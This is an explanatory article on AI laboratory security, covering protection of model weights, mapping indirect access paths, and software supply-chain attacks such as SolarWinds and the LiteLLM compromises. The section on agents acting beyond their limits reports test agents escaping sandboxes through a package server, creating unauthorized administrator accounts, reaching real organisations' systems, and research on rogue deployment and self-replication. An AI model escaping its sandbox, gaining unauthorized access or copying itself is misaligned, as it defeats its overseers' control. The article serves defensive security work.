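# AI laboratory security and the supporting systems through which model weights or agents could escape

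## Model weights, supporting systems and the two dangers

AI laboratory security protects an AI developer's models and computers against theft, and keeps the developer's own AI agents inside the limits people set for them. An agent is an AI model that works on a task with tools such as a command line or a browser. Most of the methods come from ordinary corporate security, since an AI laboratory is in most respects an ordinary company, with staff, servers and suppliers. Unlike most companies, though, it holds model weights, which are worth more than nearly everything else it has, and it runs agents that have proved able to break into other people's computers.

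Laboratories put their strongest defences around the file containing a model's weights. But a less closely guarded system can matter just as much if it holds a key to that file or provides a way out to the internet.

### The weights and where copies sit

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Training starts with a fixed structure, the model's architecture, and uses an enormous amount of data to adjust the numbers inside it until the model does useful things. The resulting weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

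The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security and AI experts for a study of how to protect model weights. It argues for guarding the weights above all else because running a stolen model costs far less than building one. Building a leading model from scratch takes chips, data and know-how, and the reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and knowledge of the architecture, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. These prices are old, but the gap between them gives thieves a reason to steal the weights.

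One copy is enough, and the loss is permanent, because the owner has no means of calling the files back. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, adds that a thief can strip out the safety training that the developer put in before release. After that the developer has no say in who uses the model or for what. (None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download. Once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it is pointless.)

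RAND assumed that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and considered this an advantage for the defender because a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than a small one. Thiergart contrasts weights with algorithmic secrets, the methods behind a model, which may fit in a couple of lines of code.

A laboratory can't simply lock a single copy in a vault, because its work needs copies in several places. RAND considered five settings:

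- training, where the numbers are still changing;
- research on trained models, including further training and testing;
- internal use by the laboratory's own staff;
- the public service, where servers run the model to answer customers;
- installations at other organisations, which run the model themselves.

The public service is hard to protect because customers expect it to be online at all hours, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. Extra, less secure copies of the weights are another weakness, and RAND lists them among the ways a thief can bypass the main defences. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at some laboratories still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected the practice to shrink.

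### Supporting systems and borrowed access

Supporting systems are the systems around the weights that serve some purpose other than storing or running them. Four kinds matter most here, and they tend to be ordinary, as an example of each shows.

Build tools include the servers that turn programmers' code into finished programs, some of which will later run beside the weights. Monitoring tools include dashboards that show engineers the health of thousands of machines, and a dashboard may need an account on every one of them. Building equipment includes data-centre cooling controllers, which the manufacturer may service remotely. Contractor access might be a login for an outside firm that tests a model before release.

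Security specialists take supporting systems seriously. RAND catalogued 38 ways an attacker might reach model weights and grouped them into nine categories. One category is the supply chain, which includes the services and equipment a laboratory uses, the outside code it builds into its own, and the vendors who hold its information. RAND's advice on suppliers explicitly covers "the air conditioners".

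Suppose a law firm leases a copier that scans documents into the firm's shared drive. To do this, the copier needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a person or program use a system. The installer, in a hurry, enters the office manager's login, which gives access to every folder on the drive, including payroll.

The leasing company's technician has no login for the drive but can get into the copier, which has access to the drive. The technician therefore has indirect access to payroll, meaning access that a person or system has only through something else it can reach. Indirect access is a problem because it doesn't appear on access lists, and nobody at the firm would list the technician among the people who can read the salaries.

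Suppose a thief gets the technician's password and uses it to move from the copier to the drive and then to the partners' computers. This is lateral movement, going from one compromised system to others inside the same organisation. The standard protection is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its job needs. The copier needs to add files to one folder but doesn't need to read any. If its login allowed nothing more, the thief couldn't get beyond the copier.

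Least privilege is among the most basic security advice, and RAND includes it in the lowest of its levels of protection. But it is easy to get wrong, because a login with more access than it needs works fine until somebody abuses it.

Indirect access can let agents out as well as let intruders in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's test agents got onto the internet from sandboxes meant to keep them offline. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. The agents got out through a package server, an internal store from which programs fetch software components without contacting the internet directly. The server had its own internet connection.

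### Theft by outsiders or staff

The older of the two dangers is that a person takes the weights. That person may be a criminal, a spy for a state or a rival company, or an employee of the laboratory.

The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about a good deal, particularly what the most capable states can do, but they nearly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that guarding against them deserves significant effort. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class of attacker as the big criminal hacking groups. The cost of defending against the two is comparable, and the defences overlap, because an outsider who has stolen an employee's credential looks just like the employee to most of the systems involved.

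By 2024, RAND knew of one clear leak of a leading model's weights and a second that it considered arguable. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Thiergart's example of a trusted insider taking valuable material is a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design, though these did not include weights.

This list is short, but that is not very reassuring. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top states' operations they knew of had never become public. Victims may also not know about a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

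### Agents acting beyond their limits

The newer danger comes from the AI systems themselves and doesn't require a thief. Thiergart argues that laboratories should treat their own AI systems as a new type of insider threat. The comparison fits in at least one respect, because an agent already has credentials and a computer inside the laboratory when it starts work. An agent can exceed its limits in three ways, which differ in where the model runs and what leaves the laboratory. Discussions of AI "escape" often conflate these, and the public evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

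A model can reach outside systems while still running on the laboratory's computers, where its developer can switch it off. The size of the weights does not prevent this, because the weights stay in place and the outgoing traffic may be only a few short requests.

This has happened more than once, and the July incident at OpenAI is not the only case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. The tests were hacking exercises against fictional targets. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed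 anything.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. That seems fair for most of the runs, because the models mistook real companies for part of the game. It seems harder to accept for one older model, which worked out that its target was real and carried on.

In another example, OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet while looking for a way into a simulated network belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The agents had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could and could not use it, which the institute identifies as a possible cause. For laboratory security, the cause makes little difference to the outcome, because a confused agent with internet access can do much the same damage as a disobedient one.

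**Running unsanctioned on the laboratory's computers.** The evaluation organisation METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This can happen without the agents or the model weights leaving the laboratory. The laboratory no longer knows what is running on its own machines, so it can't be sure of turning it off.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it able to withstand a serious effort to find and remove it. METR expected the situation to worsen within months. It had unusual access, including to the companies' most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, but it also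 let companies redact material and drop out silently, so the report is better read as an informed judgement than as an audit.

The public record so far contains a partial example of a hidden, self-sustaining population of agents. In cleaning up after the July incident, OpenAI shut down six workloads and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created on its infrastructure without authorization. The example is only partial because the agents responsible were working from test runs that staff had started. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the incident, wrote in August that leading agents would probably be capable of a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months. This is one person's forecast, though Cotra is well placed to make it.

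**Self-exfiltration** is when an AI system copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Of the forms of escape, it is the most like theft, because it also results in a working copy that the developer can't recall. As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of it happening outside an experiment. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of its three incidents.

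Experiments so far have tested the component skills of self-replication, and the results have changed quickly. *RepliBench*, a 2025 paper by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights out, starting copies on new computers and keeping them running. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models succeeded at many of the parts. In later tests by Palisade Research, agents had to break into a computer and start a model there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded about 5 percent of the time in May 2025, and its successor Opus 4.6 reached 81 percent.

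In Palisade's tests, only open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. The researchers had also told the agents to copy the weights, so the tests measure whether agents can do this, not whether they are inclined to.

The most recent results, which Anthropic published in October 2026, have the same limitation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a simulated network of eight machines on which the researchers planted a self-copying AI program. Using the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the program reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but could not combine them. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*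 (2026) notes that the tests were simplified, with some security steps removed. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, concluded that "the experiment was engineered to succeed", pointing out that the target machines required no login and that the researchers had instructed the programs to spread.

Kurtzer's objection is a good one against predictions about household gadgets, but for a laboratory the more important limitation is that GLM-5.2's weights were already public. Getting guarded weights out of a data centre is a different problem from copying a file anyone may download, and the guarded models are also far bigger. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. How much protection this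 gives a laboratory depends on how well it monitors its network.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND also created the scale that people in the field use to rate how well a laboratory protects its weights. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. A system at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL2 can stop professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort, and one at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and insiders. At SL4, a system can stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than a hundred of these a year. SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below, but RAND offers the measures as a starting point, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The study covers only the theft, copying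 or mimicry of weights, so a high level is not evidence that a laboratory can stop its agents from reaching outside systems. Laboratories do not generally publish their levels. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most of the leading ones were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind.

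## Mapping which systems can reach the weights

Before a laboratory can protect its weights, it has to know what can reach them. Much of the access is indirect, so probably no one there knows all of it. The defender's first job is therefore to draw a map that lists every system and account and links each one to whatever it can open, log in to or control.

### Drawing the map

Mapping which systems can reach the weights starts with an inventory. The law firm Mintz (2026) puts a complete inventory of internet-facing systems first in its advice on preventing breaches. A laboratory also has to include machines with no internet connection, because they can still hold keys to systems that can reach the weights.

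Accounts are harder to list than machines. Many belong to programs, such as nightly backup jobs, and a growing number belong to AI agents. Others belong to outside firms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key in 2026 that gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, though nobody took weights.

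The defender then records what each system may connect to and which credentials it holds. Network rules determine whether a dashboard can send anything to a server, and a credential determines whether the server will accept the request. The record should also include what each credential permits, since a login that can only read one status page is much less useful to an attacker than one that can copy files. The best sources are the machines' own settings and login records, because a system's owner often doesn't know which credentials other people left on it years ago.

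Once the links are recorded, an analyst can mechanically find every system with a direct or indirect path to the weights. The analyst starts at the weight store and marks everything that can open it, then marks everything that can log in to a marked system, and repeats this second step until it adds nothing new.

In the last step, the defender removes links by deleting credentials or closing connections, or deletes copies of the weights. Each copy is another starting point for the search, with its own set of systems around it, so deleting one spare copy may remove more paths than weeks of cleaning up credentials.

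RAND points out that most uses don't require flexible read access to the full weights, so a laboratory can put the weights behind a copy-resistant interface, which RAND introduces at SL3. Such an interface might accept a question for the model and return the answer, with no function for returning the weights file.

### An example with ten systems

Suppose a laboratory has one weight store and ten supporting systems. Two of the ten can open the store directly: a backup service and a deployment service, which loads the model onto the servers that handle customer requests.

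Three more systems hold a credential for the deployment service: a build server, a monitoring tool and a secrets manager. The secrets manager stores passwords and keys for other programs and provides them on request. A contractor portal and a package server can log in to the build server. Nothing else can log in to any of these seven systems, so the search stops there.

| System | What it can reach | Path at the start | After cutting the monitoring tool's credential | After also cutting the build server's |
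|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment service | Weight store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup service | Weight store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secrets manager | Deployment service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring tool | Deployment service | Yes | No | No |
| Build server | Deployment service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contractor portal | Build server | Yes | Yes | No |
| Package server | Build server | Yes | Yes | No |
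| Door-badge system | None of these | No | No | No |
| Cooling controller | None of these | No | No | No |
| Travel-booking tool | None of these | No | No | No |
| **Systems with a path** | | **7** | **6** | **3** |

Removing the monitoring tool's credential causes little inconvenience. Engineers can no longer restart a stuck service from the dashboard and have to log in and restart it themselves. They can still see whether the service is healthy if the deployment service sends its own status reports to the dashboard.

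Removing the build server's credential does more, because the contractor portal and the package server have no other route to the weights. If the laboratory could make only one cut, it should make this one, which alone reduces the number of systems that can reach them from seven to four. It is also the cut that engineers will complain about, because new versions will no longer go live automatically. A person will have to start each release, including urgent fixes that are ready overnight.

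The laboratory could reduce the number of systems below three, but its operations would be slower. It could take the weights out of the general backup service and keep one offline copy, which would slow recovery from a disk failure. It could also stop storing the deployment credential in the secrets manager and have an administrator issue a new one for each release, which would delay releases. The deployment service still needs some form of access because it loads the model.

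These numbers hold only if the map includes every link. Removing the build server's credential achieves nothing if the server can request it again from the secrets manager. The build server also still produces software that the deployment service runs, and malicious software can do harm there without a login. Finally, the count treats all paths as equal, although a breach is more likely to start at a portal that outsiders use every day than at a secrets manager deep inside the network.

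### Why simpler lists fail, and why the map goes out of date

An organisation chart is little help in mapping which systems can reach the weights, because it shows who reports to whom, not how machines in different departments are connected. The purchasing department might run the contractor portal while an engineering team runs the build server, and neither would have any reason to notice that the two systems together formed a route to the weights.

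A list of "sensitive" systems has a different flaw, which is that people tend to compile it by what each system stores. The package server would come near the bottom because it stores software components, many of which anyone can download. In the example, a list of the systems that handle weights would include two and miss the other five that have a path to them.

A correct map soon goes out of date. An engineer creates a temporary login for a migration and forgets about it, or a contractor leaves and the account stays. If somebody restores the build server's credential during an outage, that one change raises the count in the example from three back to six.

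AI agents make this worse because they can change the systems being mapped. In July 2026, OpenAI's models created 22 administrator accounts without authorization, which no map drawn before the incident could have included.

The remedy is regular checking. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, recommends that organisations regularly audit their connections to cloud services, test their assumptions about critical systems, and find and remove unused technology. Unused systems are the best ones to remove because removing them inconveniences nobody.

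### How intruders get in

The map shows where an intruder could go after getting in. Two large annual reports give figures on how intruders get in. Neither focuses on AI laboratories, so the figures indicate which methods are common but don't predict how an intruder would enter a particular laboratory.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from roughly the year to November 2025. More than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone unauthorized to have it. In the 19,905 breaches used to analyze how intruders first got in, they exploited a software flaw in 31 percent and abused credentials in 13 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that the share for software flaws was 20 percent a year earlier, and that flaws had overtaken credentials for the first time in nearly two decades.

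Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Where investigators could identify how attackers got in, they used a software flaw in 32 percent of cases, stolen credentials in 9 percent (down from 16 percent in 2024) and a compromised third party in 5 percent. Verizon's figure for software flaws is nearly the same, although Verizon pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurance brokers, while Mandiant counts only its own cases. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that the figure is about right.

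Verizon's 48 percent is the share of all breaches with any third-party involvement, whereas Mandiant's 5 percent covers only cases where an intruder used one organisation's accounts or equipment to get into another. A defender who wants to know how often intruders get in through a supplier should use Mandiant's figure, but Verizon's is a better reason to include suppliers on the map at all. Verizon also found that suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions on their cloud accounts.

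The low figures for stolen credentials are also a little misleading, because Mandiant counts voice phishing separately. In voice phishing, a caller talks an employee into handing over a password or some other form of access, and it accounted for another 11 percent. Google Cloud reports that it was the most common way in for break-ins involving cloud services, at 23 percent, and that intruders collect long-lived tokens that let them skip the usual login checks.

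Credentials also matter after an intruder gets in. Verizon classes 61 percent of the breaches as system intrusions, and stolen credentials and software flaws each played a part in 39 percent of those. The comparison comes from SpyCloud, a company with an interest in the subject, but the numbers are Verizon's. It fits the worked example, where an intruder might need a software flaw to get into the contractor portal but would need only logins after that.

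The flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw exploited most often were in internet-facing servers that handle a company's finances, operations or internal documents. Intruders used these servers as a foothold to go deeper into the network. AI laboratories have these ordinary supporting systems too.

The map can also help a laboratory decide what to fix first. Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be under attack, and that the median time for a full repair was 43 days. A laboratory that can't fix everything at once should start with the internet-facing systems that have a path to the weights.

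A laboratory should also have the map ready before an alarm goes off. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in, then hand the access to a second group that does the serious damage. Mandiant's short edition puts the median time between the break-in and the handoff at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

### Linwei Ding and ordinary access

Verizon's figures for how attackers first get in exclude misuse, its term for people abusing access they already have. Misuse of privileges made up only 3 percent of all breaches. Mandiant traced 6 percent of its cases to insiders, most of them North Korean IT workers. These small shares could understate the risk to AI secrets, since an insider committed the best-documented theft of them so far.

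Linwei Ding, the engineer in Thiergart's example of a trusted insider, joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards used with them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

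A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

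Ding was sentenced in September to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

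Ding's lawyers argued at trial that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Whether he did matters for his guilt but much less for security, because the documents had left Google's control either way.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and the Justice Department's account describes no hacking. This matters to defenders because even a disorganised thief with an employee's access took documents for about eleven months.

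A search for indirect access would not have found this, because the access was direct. A map that includes people's accounts could still show how many employees can read a given set of documents, and whether they can send them to a personal account. Cutting that access would disrupt work, though, because engineers who build supercomputers have to read about the chips. A laboratory can take away most people's access to weights with less disruption, because engineers can do a great deal of work with a model without being able to copy the file.

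### Anthropic's cuts in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes making such cuts across a whole company. Anthropic reports that in early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen security, because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers. Its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its older access controls could not handle, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly.

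Anthropic reduced the number of human and program accounts with standing access to the systems that hold its weights or its customers' data. An account with standing access has it all the time, even when no one is using it. The usual alternative is to grant access for a particular job and let it expire, which Mandiant also recommends for administrators' accounts. An intruder who steals a login without standing access may not be able to reach those systems with it.

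The company also retired some shared internal services, along with old infrastructure configurations. A shared service tends to be a junction on the map, like the build server in the example, because many systems can log in to it and it can log in to many others. Those services that remained now had to verify each other's identity before communicating, so being on the same network was no longer enough. (Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.)

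To do all this, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before going back to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the effort achieved because Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts before or after. The company admits that the work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, which is where its three July incidents happened. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, which seems right, but a map limited to the company's own systems will leave out other places where its models run.

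Anthropic is now trying to measure how much productivity it would lose by making much deeper cuts. In its safety roadmap, it describes running real workloads in prototype environments isolated from other networks. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it was planning to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments in the near future.

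The roadmap also sets a goal for January 2027 of having complete, central records of all Anthropic's critical AI development work, with AI systems searching them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. These records could help keep the map current by showing a new link soon after somebody creates it, instead of at the next audit. They would also be valuable to steal, so the map would need to include the system that holds them.

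## Build systems and software packages

In the example with ten systems, the build server supplied the software that the deployment service runs, even without a credential for that service. If an intruder can alter that software, the laboratory will install the intruder's code itself.

### From source code to a signed release

A build system usually works in five steps:

1. A programmer saves a change to the repository, the shared store that holds a project's source code, often after a colleague has reviewed it.
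2. The build server copies the source and fetches the outside components the program needs. Many of these come from public package stores, such as PyPI for the Python programming language and npm for JavaScript.
3. The server combines everything into a finished program and runs tests and security scans.
4. The server signs the program with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the key's holder and that nobody has changed it since.
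5. The server publishes the program or installs it on other machines.

Each step relies on the ones before it. A colleague who reviews source code at step 1 doesn't see what gets into the program at step 3. The signing key works on an altered program as well as on a clean one, and the machines that install the program usually check the signature, not the code. An intruder who alters the program between review and signing therefore gets a genuine signature on it.

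Because components depend on other components, step 2 can also bring in code from hundreds of people whom nobody at the laboratory has heard of. Tools that run during a build, such as security scanners, need just as much trust. They run on a machine that may hold credentials for fetching private code and publishing releases, and a malicious tool can steal those credentials without changing the product.

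### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors the computers and networks of large organisations. In 2020 it sent customers Orion updates containing malicious code. The United States and other governments blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to SecurityWeek. Russia denied any connection.

SolarWinds found that the hackers had inserted their code during Orion's automated build. They did not change the source code, so a programmer who read it would have seen nothing wrong. Customers trusted the updates because they came from the company through its usual channel.

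SolarWinds believes the hackers were in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they made a test run. The altered updates went out between March and June 2020, and the operation was discovered that December. Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters that the hackers had gone unnoticed for almost nine months, which is roughly accurate for SolarWinds's customers. For SolarWinds itself, the dwell time (the time between an intrusion's start and its discovery) was nearly two years, and possibly longer. After five months of investigation, the company still didn't know exactly when or how the hackers first got in.

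Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered update, but SolarWinds estimates that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. Press reports often gave the larger figure as the number of victims. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where the malicious code couldn't contact its operators. The hackers seem to have targeted only some of the rest. SolarWinds has an incentive to give a low number, but it says its estimate is consistent with those of US government entities and other researchers.

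The low number of victims should give an AI laboratory little reassurance. They included the US Treasury and Commerce departments, which suggests that the hackers chose the few targets they most wanted from the thousands of organisations they could access. A laboratory with valuable weights could easily be one of those few.

The US Department of Homeland Security ordered users to disconnect the software. SolarWinds tightened its staff's access. It now makes each build in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to get into all three and make the same change in each.

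### The tj-actions component

GitHub, a website where developers store code, also runs automated builds, which developers assemble partly from ready-made components called actions. In March 2025, attackers altered one action, tj-actions/changed-files, so that it copied a build's credentials into the build's log. More than 23,000 repositories used the action, according to *Critical GitHub Attack* (Schneier, 2025).

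Most of these projects relied on a version label, such as "version 45". According to Orca Security, the attackers pointed most of the labels to altered code, so a project that had used the same label for months suddenly received different code. They could do this because they had a credential for the publishing project's automated account, which had privileged access to its repository.

Orca Security treats any public project that used the action between 12 March and midday on 15 March as high risk. Private projects were less exposed because outsiders couldn't read their logs. GitHub removed the action on the afternoon of 15 March, and a clean version was back eight hours later, according to BeyondMachines.

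Users were exposed for three and a half days, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack back to November 2024. The attackers had moved through the repositories of one project, SpotBugs, to reach a second, reviewdog, and apparently used reviewdog's compromised action to reach tj-actions. This resembles lateral movement, except that the attackers crossed from one group of volunteers to another.

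BeyondMachines reports that more than 23,000 organisations were affected, but that investigators had confirmed leaked secrets in only dozens of repositories. The larger figure is better understood as the number of projects that used the action. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told users to update and to replace every exposed credential immediately; updating alone would have left the stolen credentials working.

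### The npm worm

In September 2025, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) spread through the npm package registry. Researchers named it Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's machine for credentials and posted any it found publicly. If the credentials allowed it to publish packages, it released infected versions of those packages, which spread the worm to the developers who installed them.

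The worm relied on npm accepting a new version of a package from anyone with the right credential, and on users' computers accepting new versions from npm.

VerSprite's *NPM Supply Chain Attack* dates the start of the attack to 14 September, and security researchers were publishing reports the next day. The SolarWinds attack took far longer to detect, but this response was still too slow to contain a program that spread without human help. At least 187 packages were infected by 16 September, according to Krebs on Security (2025), and they briefly included several from CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that had investigated the SolarWinds attack. A week later the count was over 500, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

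The repair began with removing the infected packages. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* notes that npm also moved to require two-factor login, a second proof of identity besides the password, when developers publish from their own machines. CISA asked organisations to review all their software that used npm packages.

LiteLLM, a maker of tools for AI developers, reports that a similar attack in May 2026, "Mini Shai-Hulud", released malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the one Mistral AI provides for using its models. LiteLLM was not affected by this attack because its software contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the package.

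### LiteLLM, twice in a year

Attackers compromised the LiteLLM package in March 2026 and again in October. The package lets a program send requests to AI models from many companies through one interface, so a machine that runs it may hold keys to several AI services as well as cloud passwords.

The March attack began on 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build, and the attackers apparently used credentials stolen through the scanner to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on 24 March. The uploads bypassed the company's release process.

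PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the LiteLLM package in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's duration is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the store and blocked the package. The download count overstates the number of victims, because an automated build may fetch the same package many times a day. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) later estimated that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to AI laboratories, was one of the companies harmed.

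People noticed the attack partly by luck, because a bug in the malicious code made machines crash. Trend Micro argues that a better programmer would have gone undetected.

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week, brought in outside investigators and rebuilt its release process from scratch. The new process, which LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes as having isolated environments and short-lived credentials, published malware seven months later.

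The cause was an old master key, in a file that someone at the company accidentally put in a public repository in May 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that staff quickly noticed, took the file down and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The key opened an experimental platform on which AI agents proposed changes to code. To do this, the platform used the GitHub credential of the account that owned all the company's repositories, rather than a limited credential made for the purpose.

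An attacker used the key on 10 October and controlled every repository from then on. On 21 October the official pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version. The company noticed after about an hour and 20 minutes. PyPI's copy was out of circulation within two hours of its release, and the other copies within three. The dwell time was 11 days, although anyone with a copy of the key could have used it since May.

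There were about 49,000 downloads this time, according to figures from the security company Wiz that appear in Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run. When Martin's article came out on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. (Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, the group that investigators linked to the March attack.)

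LiteLLM locked its public package stores, removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began replacing all its credentials. It now signs releases without a stored signing key that could be stolen.

The attacks reached a tool that many AI developers use and at least one supplier to AI laboratories. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI reports any theft of model weights. The October attacker seems to have mainly wanted to run AI models at other people's expense, since they also searched LiteLLM's internal systems mostly for keys to AI services. Someone trying to steal weights would have valued the same access more highly and might have used it more quietly.

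### Pinned versions and waiting periods

The easiest defence against a bad update is to avoid installing updates automatically. A pinned build specifies one exact version of each component. The safest kind of pin also includes a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and the build rejects any file that doesn't match it.

Pinning would have protected many users of LiteLLM. The March attack did not affect the company's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with its components pinned. PyPI estimates from the download rate that 40 to 50 percent of all installations took the newest version. Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon* points out that LiteLLM's own build also fetched the Trivy scanner without specifying a version. Pinning Trivy might have stopped the attack before it reached LiteLLM's users.

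In the tj-actions attack, projects that had pinned a version tag still got the altered code because the attacker moved the tag to it. Pinning a commit hash prevents this kind of substitution, since different code has a different hash.

Pinning does not help when the pinned version is itself compromised. An Orion customer who had pinned an altered update would have kept it. An organisation that never updates its pins also keeps every flaw in the old versions.

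PyPI therefore also recommends setting computers to wait, for example, three days after a release is published before installing it. Both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases were available for less time than that. But a three-day wait would not have protected SolarWinds' customers, because the altered updates went undetected for months.

Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. In both Verizon's and Mandiant's figures, intruders most often got in through software flaws, so a laboratory that delays every update by three days may be avoiding a rare danger by exposing itself to a common one. PyPI's answer is to let security updates through immediately, which seems sensible, although someone must decide which updates qualify. A waiting period also depends on other people to find the malware. In March, crashes on the computers of people who had not waited helped to raise the alarm.

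### Short-lived credentials

PyPI offers package maintainers a system called Trusted Publishers, which issues a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent one to steal. A credential that expires in minutes is of little use to an attacker who finds it in a log or an old file. LiteLLM adopted the system after March.

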